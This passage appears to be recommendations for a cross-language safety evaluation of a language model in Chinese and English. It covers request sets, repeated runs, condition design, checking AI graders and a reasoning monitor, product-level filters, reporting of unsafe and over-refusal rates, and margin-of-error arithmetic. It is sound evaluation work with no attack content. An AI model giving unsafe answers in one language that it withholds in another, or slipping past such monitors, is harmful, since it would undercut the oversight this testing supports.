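1. Have native speakers write half the requests in Chinese and half in English, then have people translate each half into the other language. If the model looks less safe in Chinese only on requests that began in English, translation is the likely cause. Include borderline requests, and harmless ones that resemble the harmful ones.
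2. Use many requests, since extra runs cannot make up for a narrow set, and run each about five times in each language. In a set of 79 cybersecurity tasks that the institutes ran ten times, about half the tasks had mixed results. The uncertainty fell over the first five runs and then levelled off.
3. Vary the language of the request, the language of the reasoning and the country label separately. With two languages for each and three labels (none, China and the United States), there are 12 conditions. A thousand requests with five runs each would produce 60,000 answers, so a smaller team could use all 12 conditions on only some of the requests.
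4. Have bilingual people grade a random sample from each language without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. The sample must include answers that the AI grader marked as safe, because that is where missed failures would be. Then give the AI grader translations of the same answers and see whether its verdicts change.
5. Check the monitor in the same way, using reasoning with known warning signs in both languages.
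6. Test the model both by itself and inside the finished product, which may have separate filters. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both.
7. Publish the unsafe rate in each language, how many requests fail in both, how much changes between runs, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average. Frontier Model Forum also advises giving results by type of harm and showing how often graders disagree.

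Before seeing any results, the testers should decide how large a difference they would treat as negligible. They can then check whether the test is large enough to rule out a difference of that size. For a single run in each language with nearly equal unsafe rates, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √(share of outcomes that differ / number of requests).

In the example, 8 percent of 1,000 outcomes differ, so the margin is about 1.8 percentage points. A test of that size can rule out a gap of 2 points but not 1 point, which would take about 3,100 requests. With 156 tasks and a quarter of outcomes differing, as in the Korean comparison, the margin is nearly 8 points. The testers should set a separate limit for the number of differences due to language, because the 50 in the example would pass any limit on the gap.

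For the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, the limit should apply to the rate of unsafe answers in each language rather than the gap between languages, because a model could be equally unsafe in both. Even a test that finds no unsafe answers leaves some doubt about the true rate. If that rate were 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 independent requests would find no unsafe answers about 5 percent of the time.
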